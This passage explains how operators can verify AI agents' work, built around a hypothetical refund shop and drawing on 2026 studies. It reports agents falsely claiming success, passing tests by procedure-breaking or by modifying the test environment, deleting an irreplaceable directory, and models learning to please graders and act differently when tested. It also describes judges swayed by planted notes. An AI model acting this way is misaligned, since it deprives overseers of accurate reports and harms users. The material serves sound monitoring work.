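Agents' reports are also unreliable in everyday programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

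Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done", leaving the developer's request unfinished.

In another case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". An older version had passed the health check, and it was still running because the new one had not started. An operator can prevent this error by including the version number in the health check's reply and having the harness compare it with the version the agent meant to deploy.

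Sorting out an unfaithful report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raised the average.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses a language model and their list of error types to check each claim against the record of the run. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Without the list, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. An operator who keeps full records can therefore catch many false reports automatically. But the detector only compares the report with the record, so it would pass an accurate report of a refund that broke the policy.

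### The right result by the wrong procedure

A supervisor that ignores the agent's report and checks only the result needs an agreed test of "working". Operators of ordinary services also disagree about what to test, including whether checks should be shallow or deep, but they can decide once, for all requests. An agent gets a new task each time, often in ordinary language, and Steinder and Franke argue that comparing the system's state with a desired state is not enough to verify such a goal.

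Even a correct final state may not be enough. Suppose the policy requires the refund agent to confirm a customer's identity, and the agent skips this step but pays £40 to someone who is owed £40. The accounts are correct, but the agent may pay a thief the next time it skips the check.

Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success: the agent reaches the right final state but violates the required procedure on the way. It differs from false success, the subject of Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), in which the agent claims a result that does not exist. To exclude corrupt successes, Cao and colleagues score each run as

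U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆,

where U is 1 if the final state is right and 0 if not. Each I is 1 if the run passes one of six checks and 0 if it fails, so a single failure reduces the score to zero. The checks ask whether the agent:

- followed the policy
- described the policy correctly
- did what it claimed to have done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions.

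The stricter score greatly reduced the success rates on τ-bench:

| Model | Retail, final state only | Retail, with the six checks | Airline, final state only | Airline, with the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking when only the final state counted, but lower when the procedure counted too. An operator who compared only final states would have chosen Mistral-Large-3, which broke the rules more often.

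These percentages give serious and minor violations equal weight, so a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden payment. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs it had classed as corrupt successes and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, but this check could not reveal violations that GPT-5 had missed. The shop should count violations by type, because an unauthorised payment needs a faster response than an unanswered question.

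On some tasks, the benchmark's database check also marked agents wrong for using legitimate solutions that its designers had not listed. Designers of a standard benchmark missed valid solutions, so a team writing its own tests should expect to miss some too.

### When the component adapts to the test

A web server treats health checks differently from other requests only if a programmer writes code for that, but a model can learn to treat checks differently during training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what it predicts the grader will reward, even when its developers want something else.

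In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to complete a coding task.

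A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 later on.

None of these versions had received safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The result still matters for supervision because Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a deployed model as a kind of grader. If the refund agent's model has this tendency and can recognise a test refund, it may follow the policy more carefully in tests than with customers.

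### A new problem or gray failure?

Steinder and Franke consider failure detection for agents a new kind of problem. They argue that earlier platforms could rely on programs to report their status truthfully, whereas agents under pressure may invent successes or delete evidence of failure. In their view, solving it requires formal theory with no direct precedent in operating systems or cloud platforms.

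They list five types of failure specific to agents: plans that fail despite returning a success code, lost or stale context, poor coordination between agents, errors that spread silently, and concealment. All except concealment have close parallels in ordinary services. The ChEMBL database returned a success code with the wrong count, and core 59's error spread silently until files went missing. A ZooKeeper server can reply `imok` when it cannot serve anyone, so earlier platforms could not fully rely on self-reports either.

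*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) treats the problem as gray failure. It defines an agent's gray failure as a sustained period in which the agent still responds in the correct format but is worse than normal at solving some tasks. Other agents score its answers, and low scores serve as evidence of failure, much as callers' errors did in Panorama. A single wrong answer does not count as a gray failure, because healthy agents make mistakes too.

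This definition lets operators reuse methods from ordinary services, but it covers only part of what the shop needs to know. If the refund agent drops from 95% correct to 85% and stays there, it has a gray failure. At a steady 95% it counts as healthy, although it still gets 50 requests a day wrong. The experiments also simulated degradation by replacing a strong model with a weaker one. This makes an agent less capable but does not test whether the method can detect concealment.

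The evidence supports treating a decline in quality as gray failure, since an operator can measure the decline over many runs without trusting the agent's reports. But an operator cannot tell from an average whether a particular customer received the right refund. To find out, the shop has to check that customer's payment against the order and the policy.

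## Checking whether the task was done

A shop has to check where the money ended up to find out whether a customer got the right refund. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark likewise argue that only the programs at the two ends of an exchange over a computer network can fully confirm that it worked.

### The end-to-end argument

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from computer A to computer B as its main example. A reads the file from its disk, a network carries it in packets, and B writes it to its own disk. The disk may return wrong data, a program may copy a block incorrectly, the network may lose a packet, or either machine may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these threats. B therefore reads the finished copy back from its disk and computes a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. If that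 number differs from the original's checksum, the transfer starts again.

Programmers at M.I.T. skipped that last step because they trusted their network, which checked every packet on each hop between gateways. The network did not check data while a gateway held it in memory, and one faulty gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million. The programmers repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through the network and had to correct the damaged files by hand from old listings.

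Checks during a task still save work. If a network loses 1% of packets and a file has 500, only about 0.7% of transfers (0.99⁵⁰⁰) arrive whole, so copying the file would take about 150 attempts if each one resent the whole file. Resending lost packets individually avoids nearly all of these attempts. Heartbeats and readiness checks similarly reduce the number of failed agent runs, but they can't confirm that a run succeeded.

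The same argument applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent an acknowledgement to the sender when it had delivered a message. This was of little use to applications, because delivery didn't show that the receiving program had acted on the message. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that the useful acknowledgement is "I did it", sent by the receiving application. An agent's "I did it" can be false, so the shop has to check another record. The closest one to the customer's bank account is the payment provider's list of settled payments.

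Checking a refund is also harder than checking a file, because the shop has no original to compare it with and must work out the right amount itself.

### Five kinds of check

Two things make evidence about a result more trustworthy: it comes from close to the end, and the agent could not have produced it just by writing text. That gives an order of preference, with people last because of their cost:

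| Check | Cost | Coverage | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the resulting state: does the settled payment equal the amount due? | Code for each type of task, then very little per run | Runs whose right result code can work out | Skipped procedures, unexpected side effects, bugs in the check |
| Test conditions that must hold: refunds on an order never exceed its price | A few rules | Every run, even if the right result is unknown | A wrong refund within the limits |
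| Compare the report with the record: a message saying "refunded" needs a successful payment call | Full logs, and often a model to read them | Claims about actions | An accurate report of a wrong refund |
| Ask a model judge | One or more model calls per run | Almost any task | Confident false claims, side effects |
| Ask a person | Minutes or hours per run | Any task, but few runs | Mistakes buried in long runs |

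Banks have long used the second kind. Saltzer and colleagues note that a bank's audits catch both withdrawals from the wrong account and coordination errors in the underlying database, so the bank can tolerate those database errors if they are very rare.

An operator who uses several checks on one run needs a rule for when they disagree. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes checking programs automatically, gives priority to the state of the environment whenever it bears on a requirement. This is because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking when it didn't, and only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled.

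### What a state check misses

A state check can't catch a corrupt success, because the final state doesn't show whether the agent followed the procedure. Zhang and colleagues' checking programs therefore search the transcript for required steps, such as getting confirmation before a refund. If the available evidence can't show whether the agent met a requirement, the program must mark that requirement as unchecked, which is more useful to an operator than an invented test.

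A check may also look at too little of the state. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. An operator can catch such damage by recording the state of everything the agent can change, both before and after the run, and flagging any difference that the task did not call for.

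The check itself can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run on τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service tasks. The user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the others cost. The agent made every required change and correctly answered $402 + $306 = $708, but failed because the check required the text "1628" in its reply.

Expert review does not remove all such errors. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Of the 500 tasks kept in a verified set, 26 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. Another group scored 100% on the set without solving any task, because the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify.

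*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors new checks contain. The researchers wrote programs that inspect the state of 33 desktop applications and tried them on 450 simple tasks. A language model also assessed each run, and its verdict differed from the program's on 159. The program was at fault in 76 of these cases, and an automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of them. The test would have missed any error on which both verdicts agreed. A shop that writes a check for refunds should therefore try it on several hundred past refunds, compare its verdicts with a second assessment, and have a person look at every disagreement.

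### Failures that agents report as successes

Advani measured how often failed agents claim success. The larger of two data sets contains 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by models from eight families. The benchmark counts a run as successful if the final state matches a reference, whatever the agent says. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully" or "has been", for example, counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as unclear.

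The second set comes from AppWorld, a collection of tasks in simulated apps such as shopping, payments and music. The agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes, so Advani did not have to interpret its wording. The study used 1,879 failed runs from two agent designs that sometimes write "fail". Two other designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so their reports gave no information about whether the task was done.

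| Tasks | Runs | Failures | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All customer service | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | none |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether a fix worked. That may be why false claims were so rare there, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom differs from the other domains in other ways. Across the customer-service tasks, the share of failures involving false claims also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking.

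### Judges against word counts

Advani next tested whether model judges could pick out the false successes. The measure was AUROC, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by comparing pairs. Here, it is the share of all possible pairs of one false and one true success in which the judge gives the false success the higher suspicion score. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. If a judge gives two false successes suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

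Five judge models read the customer-service transcripts under several sets of instructions, such as working through a checklist or going turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.640, when it did not see the agent's closing message. With the message, it scored 0.576. Giving it the benchmark's full task specification did not help (0.632). Confident wording misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

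Simple classifiers that count the words and word pairs in a transcript did better. They learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. One reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. A similar classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld using only the sequence of calls the agent made to the apps. Agents that falsely claimed success had often read a lot of data without changing anything. An operator can catch some of these false claims without a classifier by requiring at least one successful write in any run that claims to have changed something.

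The AppWorld results are less useful to a supervisor than they look. All the runs in that set had failed, so the classifier learned to separate false claims of success from honest admissions of failure, while the shop needs to separate false claims from true ones. Judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but they had to say whether the agent completed its task, and a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

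Advani also reports that the customer-service classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each flags the same share of runs. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. A judge that flags 10% of runs when 45% are false successes can find at most 22% of them, even if every flag is right. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

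Using set phrases to label the failures is another weakness, because an agent that wrongly tells a customer "I cannot refund this" counts as honest. A person who read 200 of the failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels, but the study left the unclear fifth of failures out of the tests. The classifier might also have learned to recognise the labelling phrases. Advani tested this by hiding the closing message, and the AUROC fell only from 0.932 to 0.924 on an easier split of the data, so the rest of the run was almost as informative.

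The classifier depends heavily on the domain it was trained on. It scored about 0.69 at best when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83, but the shop would have to collect those examples itself.

### Newer judges, and judges with tools

The judges in Advani's study were older models that could only read. Later studies tested stronger models and gave some of them tools. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had judges decide whether web agents had succeeded, using the agent's steps and the text of the final web page. The best judges, including GPT-5.6, reached an AUROC of about 0.92. This is not directly comparable with Advani's 0.64, because its failures included ones that the agent had not disguised as successes. The judges were good at noticing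 when an agent repeated itself, but bad at noticing unintended side effects.

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title as the term for a judge that runs its own checks, such as opening a file or probing the environment, and bases its verdict on what it finds. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models as judges on 516 runs, with and without tools for such checks. It scored them by F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the successes and is usually right when it reports one. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77.

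The gains were smaller on database tasks, the kind most like refunds. GPT-5-mini went from 66 to 67 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 66 to 73. For comparison, a judge that approves everything scores 67 if half the runs are successes. Access to the database is therefore not enough, because the judge also has to choose the right query and interpret the result.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges with tools on about 980 runs each and found that they were right 70.5% to 76.3% of the time. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned 11% of correct verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate judge without the note.

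In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, but it still failed the run, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence". In at least two-thirds of the verdicts that the note made wrong for the two Claude models, the judge had likewise reached the right conclusion first. A one-line instruction to ignore earlier verdicts cut the share of overturned verdicts from 18% to 5% for Sonnet 4.6, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

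An operator should therefore keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's instructions and try leaving out the agent's closing message too. Brown and colleagues found that a note placed among the agent's own messages still had about half the effect.

Code is still the better way to check a task when it can read the result. On 120 desktop tasks, Wei and colleagues' checking programs agreed with human reviewers on 113, while a model judge working from screenshots agreed on 95. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the error is easy to miss in a screenshot but clear in the file.

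A model can also write the checking program instead of giving the verdict. This suits an operator whose agents do many different tasks, because the operator can read the program and test it before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of such programs with official ones using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two verdicts agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Their programs reached 0.79 on τ²-bench. The same model reached only 0.16 to 0.73 when it worked in seven other harnesses. The 0.79 is probably flattering, because Zhang and colleagues had designed their system on those tasks. On a set of terminal tasks added later, it reached 0.47. The programs erred mainly by rejecting correct work, which costs an operator time but lets few failures through.

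### Alarms at the refund shop

Suppose the refund agent reports 23 of its 50 daily errors as successes, close to the share in Advani's airline and retail tasks. Those 23 could be the 20 payments that were too high or went to people who were owed nothing, plus 3 refunds that never arrived in full. In the other 27, the agent wrongly tells the customer that it can't pay.

Now suppose a model judge catches 80% of false successes and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 correct runs. That is better than any judge in Advani's study. Each day it raises

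0.8 × 23 + 0.1 × 950 = 18 + 95 = 113 alarms,

of which only 16% are right. At three minutes each, staff would spend more than five and a half hours on them. Correct runs outnumber false successes by 41 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate swamps the real ones. For half the alarms to be right, the judge could wrongly flag no more than 1.9% of correct runs.

A direct check of the state could look like this in Python:

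```python
def refund_is_right(run, order_before, ledger):
    due = amount_due(order_before, run.request)
    to_customer = ledger.total(run.id, order_before.account)
    to_anyone = ledger.total(run.id)
    return to_customer == due and to_anyone == due
```

The function checks the refund without reading the agent's message. `order_before` is a copy of the order from before the run, which the check needs because an order has nothing owing once the agent has refunded it. `amount_due` is the refund policy written as code. The next two lines add up the settled payments from this run, first to the customer's account and then to all accounts. The refund is right only if both totals equal the amount due. This catches missing payments, wrong amounts, double payments within the run and payments to the wrong person. It also catches wrong refusals, where the amount due is above zero but the total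 paid is zero.

Some refunds depend on judgement, such as whether a photo shows a damaged item. Suppose the code can settle 900 of the 1,000 requests, errors are spread evenly, and bugs make the check reject 2% of the correct runs it covers:

| | Model judge | State check |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 113 | 62 |
| Alarms that are right | 18 (16%) | 45 (73%) |
| False successes found, of 23 | 18 | 21 |
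| Wrong refusals found, of 27 | 0 | 24 |

The judge finds no wrong refusals here because it checks only for false claims of success. The shop can still use it for the 100 requests that the code can't settle, where it would add about 11 alarms a day, 2 of them correct. The state check's advantage depends on the quality of its code. If the code wrongly rejected 15% of correct runs, it would raise 128 false alarms, more than the judge raises.

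### Work without an outcome to query

Parts of a research report, a piece of advice or a design can usually be checked, even when no database entry shows whether the whole is right. An operator can rerun a report's calculations, look up its sources, and test whether a design stays within its load limits. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a judge that checks AI research this way. The judge has the same computing environment as the agent, and when a claim looks suspicious and reading can't settle it, the judge reruns calculations that need little computing power. Each of its findings must cite line numbers, file names or exact values, and a separate program penalises vague findings. These rules make the judge's own mistakes easier to find.

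Those checks can't show whether the agent asked a sensible question or whether its conclusion follows. Even some results that look simple are hard to check with code. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks that their programs could not fully check. For example, a program can find the boxes and the arrow in a diagram but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly joins the right two boxes.

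For such work, people have to review a sample. If an agent writes 1,000 reports a day, 5% of them wrong, and staff read 20 at random, they find one bad report a day on average and none on 36% of days. On average, the other 49 bad reports go out unnoticed. Random sampling therefore measures the quality of the work but stops few individual errors. Staff can stop more of the serious ones by also reading every report on which a lot of money or someone's safety depends.

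The sample should include work that other checks have passed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Such an audit can find runs that were wrongly failed, but not runs that were wrongly passed. If the shop read only the runs that raised an alarm, it would never see the 5 false successes that the judge misses each day among the 887 runs without one. If staff read 50 of those 887 runs a day, they would find about 8 of the missed false successes in a month.

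Human reviewers also disagree with each other. Two reviewers working for Rahman and colleagues judged whether long agent runs contained a decisive mistake, and their kappa was 0.77. If half the runs contained one, the reviewers agreed on about 88% of them. A third reviewer settled most of their disagreements. If two of the shop's reviewers often disagree about the same kind of refund, the policy is probably unclear, and the shop should fix it before blaming the agent.

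## Telling a degraded agent from ordinary error

Checking each refund finds mistakes, but a mistake doesn't prove that the agent has got worse. The refund agent makes about 50 mistakes a day in 1,000 refunds when nothing is wrong with it. That number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so it reaches 60 or more on about one day in twelve.

### Objectives and error budgets

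Operators of ordinary services first decide how many failures they will accept by setting a service-level objective (SLO), which Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes as a target level for a service's reliability. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues against a target of 100%, because each further gain in reliability costs more, delays new features, and is hardly noticeable to users.

An error budget is the number of failures that an objective permits. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with an objective of 99.99% may fail 250 of them. At Google, developers can release new versions while some of the budget is left. If failures use it up, releases stop for a time and the developers work on reliability.

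Suppose the shop sets an objective of 94% over 30 days. Out of 30,000 requests, the agent can get up to 1,800 wrong and still meet it, and at its usual 95% it gets about 1,500 wrong. An objective of exactly 95% would be too strict, because a sound agent would miss it by chance in about half of all months. The shop also needs separate limits for the agent's worst mistakes, since paying a stranger is worse than underpaying a customer by £2. Google gives the similar example of a contacts app, where a missing profile picture is a nuisance but showing one user's private contacts to another could justify shutting the service down.

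Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends alerts based on the burn rate, which is the actual error rate divided by the rate the objective allows. At a burn rate of 1, the error budget lasts exactly 30 days. One recommended alert calls an engineer if the burn rate over an hour exceeds 14.4, which would use 2% of the budget in that hour. With an objective of 99.9%, the alert goes off when the error rate exceeds 1.44%. With the shop's objective of 94%, it would go off only if more than about 86% of refunds were wrong, and with an objective of 90% it could never go off.

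A slower alert suits the agent better. Google suggests opening a ticket for staff when the burn rate over three days exceeds 1, which for the shop means more than 6% of refunds were wrong. If the agent's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the three-day average error rate would pass 6% after about 14 hours.

### Detecting a lasting fall

Statisticians have methods for detecting such a change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring a language model as change-point detection. The monitor updates a statistic W after each result and raises an alarm the first time W exceeds a threshold b. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

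A common choice for W is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. For a fall from 95% to 90%, it could look like this in Python:

```python
def update(score, wrong):
    step = 0.693 if wrong else -0.054
    return max(0, score + step)
```

Each change in the score depends on how likely the result is from a degraded agent compared with a sound one. A wrong refund is twice as likely from the degraded agent (10% against 5%), so it adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. A correct refund is slightly less likely (90% against 95%), so it subtracts 0.054. A sound agent's score keeps falling back to zero, while a degraded agent's score tends to climb.

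With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes about 200 requests after the drop, or about five hours at the shop, and a sound agent triggers a false alarm about every 11 days. Raising the threshold to 7 increases the delay to about 300 requests but reduces false alarms to about one every 82 days. The shop should prefer the higher threshold, since two more hours at 90% add only about four wrong refunds.

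This calculation assumes that the shop learns whether each refund was right. The state check described earlier can judge only 900 of the 1,000 daily requests, and it wrongly rejects 2% of correct decisions. Its daily alarms would rise from 62 to 106, so the fall in accuracy would still be obvious within a day.

The success rate can also fall because the work has become harder. After Christmas, for instance, the shop may receive more gift returns without receipts. To tell a change in the agent from a change in the work, the shop has to give the agent the same work again.

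### Test tasks and how many to run

Test tasks, which have known right answers, are the counterpart of the artificial requests that operators send to a web service to check that it works. Google recommends such requests for services with little traffic, where a single failure can otherwise look like a crisis. If a service with a 99.9% objective gets ten requests in an hour and one fails, its burn rate for that hour is 100.

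One artificial request can reveal that a web server is down, but one test task reveals almost nothing about a success rate. The number of tasks needed is

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is the normal success rate and p₁ the lower rate that the shop wants to detect. This is a rearranged version of the formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator. The value of z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate and is 1.645 for 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real fall, and is 0.842 for 80%. For a fall from 95% to 90%,

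n = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 150.

Smaller falls need far more tasks:

| Fall from 95% to | Test tasks | Time at one task every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3,100 | 22 days |
| 93% | 820 | 6 days |
| 90% | 150 | 25 hours |
| 85% | 44 | 7 hours |

A monitor that expects a heartbeat every 10 seconds detects a crash within 25 seconds because a dead agent misses every heartbeat, while a running one on the network described earlier misses 1%. A heartbeat is therefore 100 times as likely to be missed if the agent is dead. A wrong refund is only twice as likely from the degraded agent as from the sound one, so the monitor needs many wrong refunds to reach the same confidence.

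The formula is approximate because it replaces the exact binomial distribution with a normal curve, as does *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. With 150 tasks, an alarm set at 12 or more mistakes has a 7% chance of going off when the agent has not degraded and an 83% chance of detecting the fall. Raising the threshold to 13 lowers those chances to 4% and 75%.

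It also assumes that the shop already knows the old rate was 95%. If the shop has to measure that rate too, it needs about 340 runs before the change and 340 after it.

### Getting more from each run

At 38,000 tokens a run, the agent reads 5.7 million tokens to process 150 test refunds, or 15% of what it reads in a day of real work. Other agents cost far more to test. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) considers an agent that costs $5 to $15 a run. Testing a new version by running it 100 times on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments were much cheaper, at $227 for 7,605 runs, so the cost of testing depends on the agent.

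Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. If the refund agent gets 3 of 30 test tasks wrong, its apparent success rate is 90%, but a sound agent would get at least 3 wrong 19% of the time. The right verdict is therefore inconclusive, and the shop should run more tasks. A sequential test keeps running tasks until the evidence is strong enough for a pass or a fail. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it cut the number of runs by 78%.

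Giving the agent the same tasks before and after a change and comparing the results task by task also reduces the amount of testing needed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the tasks whose result changed. Let b be the number of tasks that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the model has not changed, each of these b + c tasks is equally likely to have gone either way.

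Suppose an agent gets 8 of 150 tasks wrong before a model update and 15 wrong after it, with nine tasks newly wrong and two newly right. If the update made no difference, each of those eleven changes would be equally likely to go either way, and nine or more would be newly wrong only 3.3% of the time. The update therefore probably did harm. Comparing only the two totals would put the chance of such a result at about 6%. On large sets of benchmark questions, Kübler and colleagues could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3% to a real decline.

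Comparing results task by task helps less if the agent's results vary from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is a task's success rate. An agent that always fails the same 5% of tasks scores 1, and any new failure is strong evidence of a change. An agent that fails each task 5% of the time scores 0.81. Its results change by chance on many tasks, so the comparison helps very little.

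Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping tasks whose result is unlikely to change, which cut one benchmark by almost half. This is risky for an agent, because a new fault may affect tasks that have always been easy. For example, a broken gift-card tool would go unnoticed if the shop had dropped its gift-card tests.

### Cheaper signals

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers return these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a probe that requests a single token and compares the returned probabilities with those from earlier requests. Sending it every hour costs $0.14 a year. The study tracked 189 models at 10 providers for over four months and detected nine likely changes among 14 models at one provider, Fireworks.

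A change in the probabilities is a good reason to run the 150 test tasks at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled round. It isn't a reason to stop the agent, because the change may make the agent better, worse or no different.

Other substitutes for accuracy, such as the consistency of a model's answers, can also mislead. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in 30 conversations of 100 turns each. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but long after most of the accuracy had gone, and it rose between turns 6 and 15. Accuracy also fell within the first 20 turns, before a detector could have learned the model's normal behavior.

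### How closely test tasks resemble real work

Test tasks measure only the kinds of work they contain. Google warns that artificial requests cover a small part of what users do, and that counting successful ones can hide failures users experience. If the shop combined 1,000 test refunds at 99% with 1,000 real ones at 90%, the overall rate of 94.5% would meet its objective, so it should report the two rates separately.

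The shop can make its tests more realistic by building them from past requests that staff have settled and adding new tests as the work changes. It must also delete the notes the agent saves during tests. Otherwise the agent may find last week's answer in its memory, and the test will no longer measure whether the agent can apply the policy.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, especially if it is inclined to please graders, a tendency Højmark and colleagues measured. A refund test can be easy to recognise if, for instance, the customer is called "Test User" or the payment tool never moves money. The shop can check for this by comparing the agent's success on test tasks with its success on real refunds of the same kind, as judged by the state check. A large gap means either that the tests are easier or that the agent treats them differently, and in both cases the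 shop should rely on the real refunds.

### MeshHeal: comparing agents with their neighbours

If several agents do the same kind of work, a supervisor can compare them. MeshHeal, which treats a lasting decline as gray failure, does this in a network without a central controller, where each agent communicates only with its neighbours. Chen and colleagues designed it to protect the current task before there is enough evidence to judge the agent.

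Another agent therefore reviews every output before anyone uses it:

1. A neighbour with the relevant ability scores the output three times, from 0 to 1, and MeshHeal takes the median.
2. If the median is 0.40 or less, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers form a committee. They score the output, read each other's reasons and score it again.
3. If the average of their final scores is 0.40 or less, the reviewers write corrected versions and a reviewer combines them into a replacement. The low score still counts against the original agent.

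The rule for differing scores rarely matters. It requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55, and the standard deviation of three scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.58, so the rule applies only when the reviewer's scores differ almost as much as they can.

To judge the agent over time, MeshHeal calculates its shortfall on each output, which is the average recent score of its normal neighbours on the same kind of work minus its own score. It averages the last eight shortfalls to get x and then computes

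z = (x − m) / max(m − q, 0.10),

where m is the median of the neighbours' own average shortfalls and q is their 25th percentile. The denominator measures how much healthy agents vary. If x is 0.30, m is 0.02 and q is −0.03, the denominator is 0.10 and z is 2.8.

The value of z determines the agent's state once there are at least three scores to compare:

| State | Work the agent receives | Next change |
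|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary tasks | Watched if z reaches 1.2; isolated after two updates in a row at 2.0 or more |
| Watched | Ordinary tasks, with a committee review of every output | Normal if z drops below 1.2; isolated after two updates in a row at 2.0 or more |
| Isolated | Only recovery probes | Watched if z drops below 2.0 after a probe |

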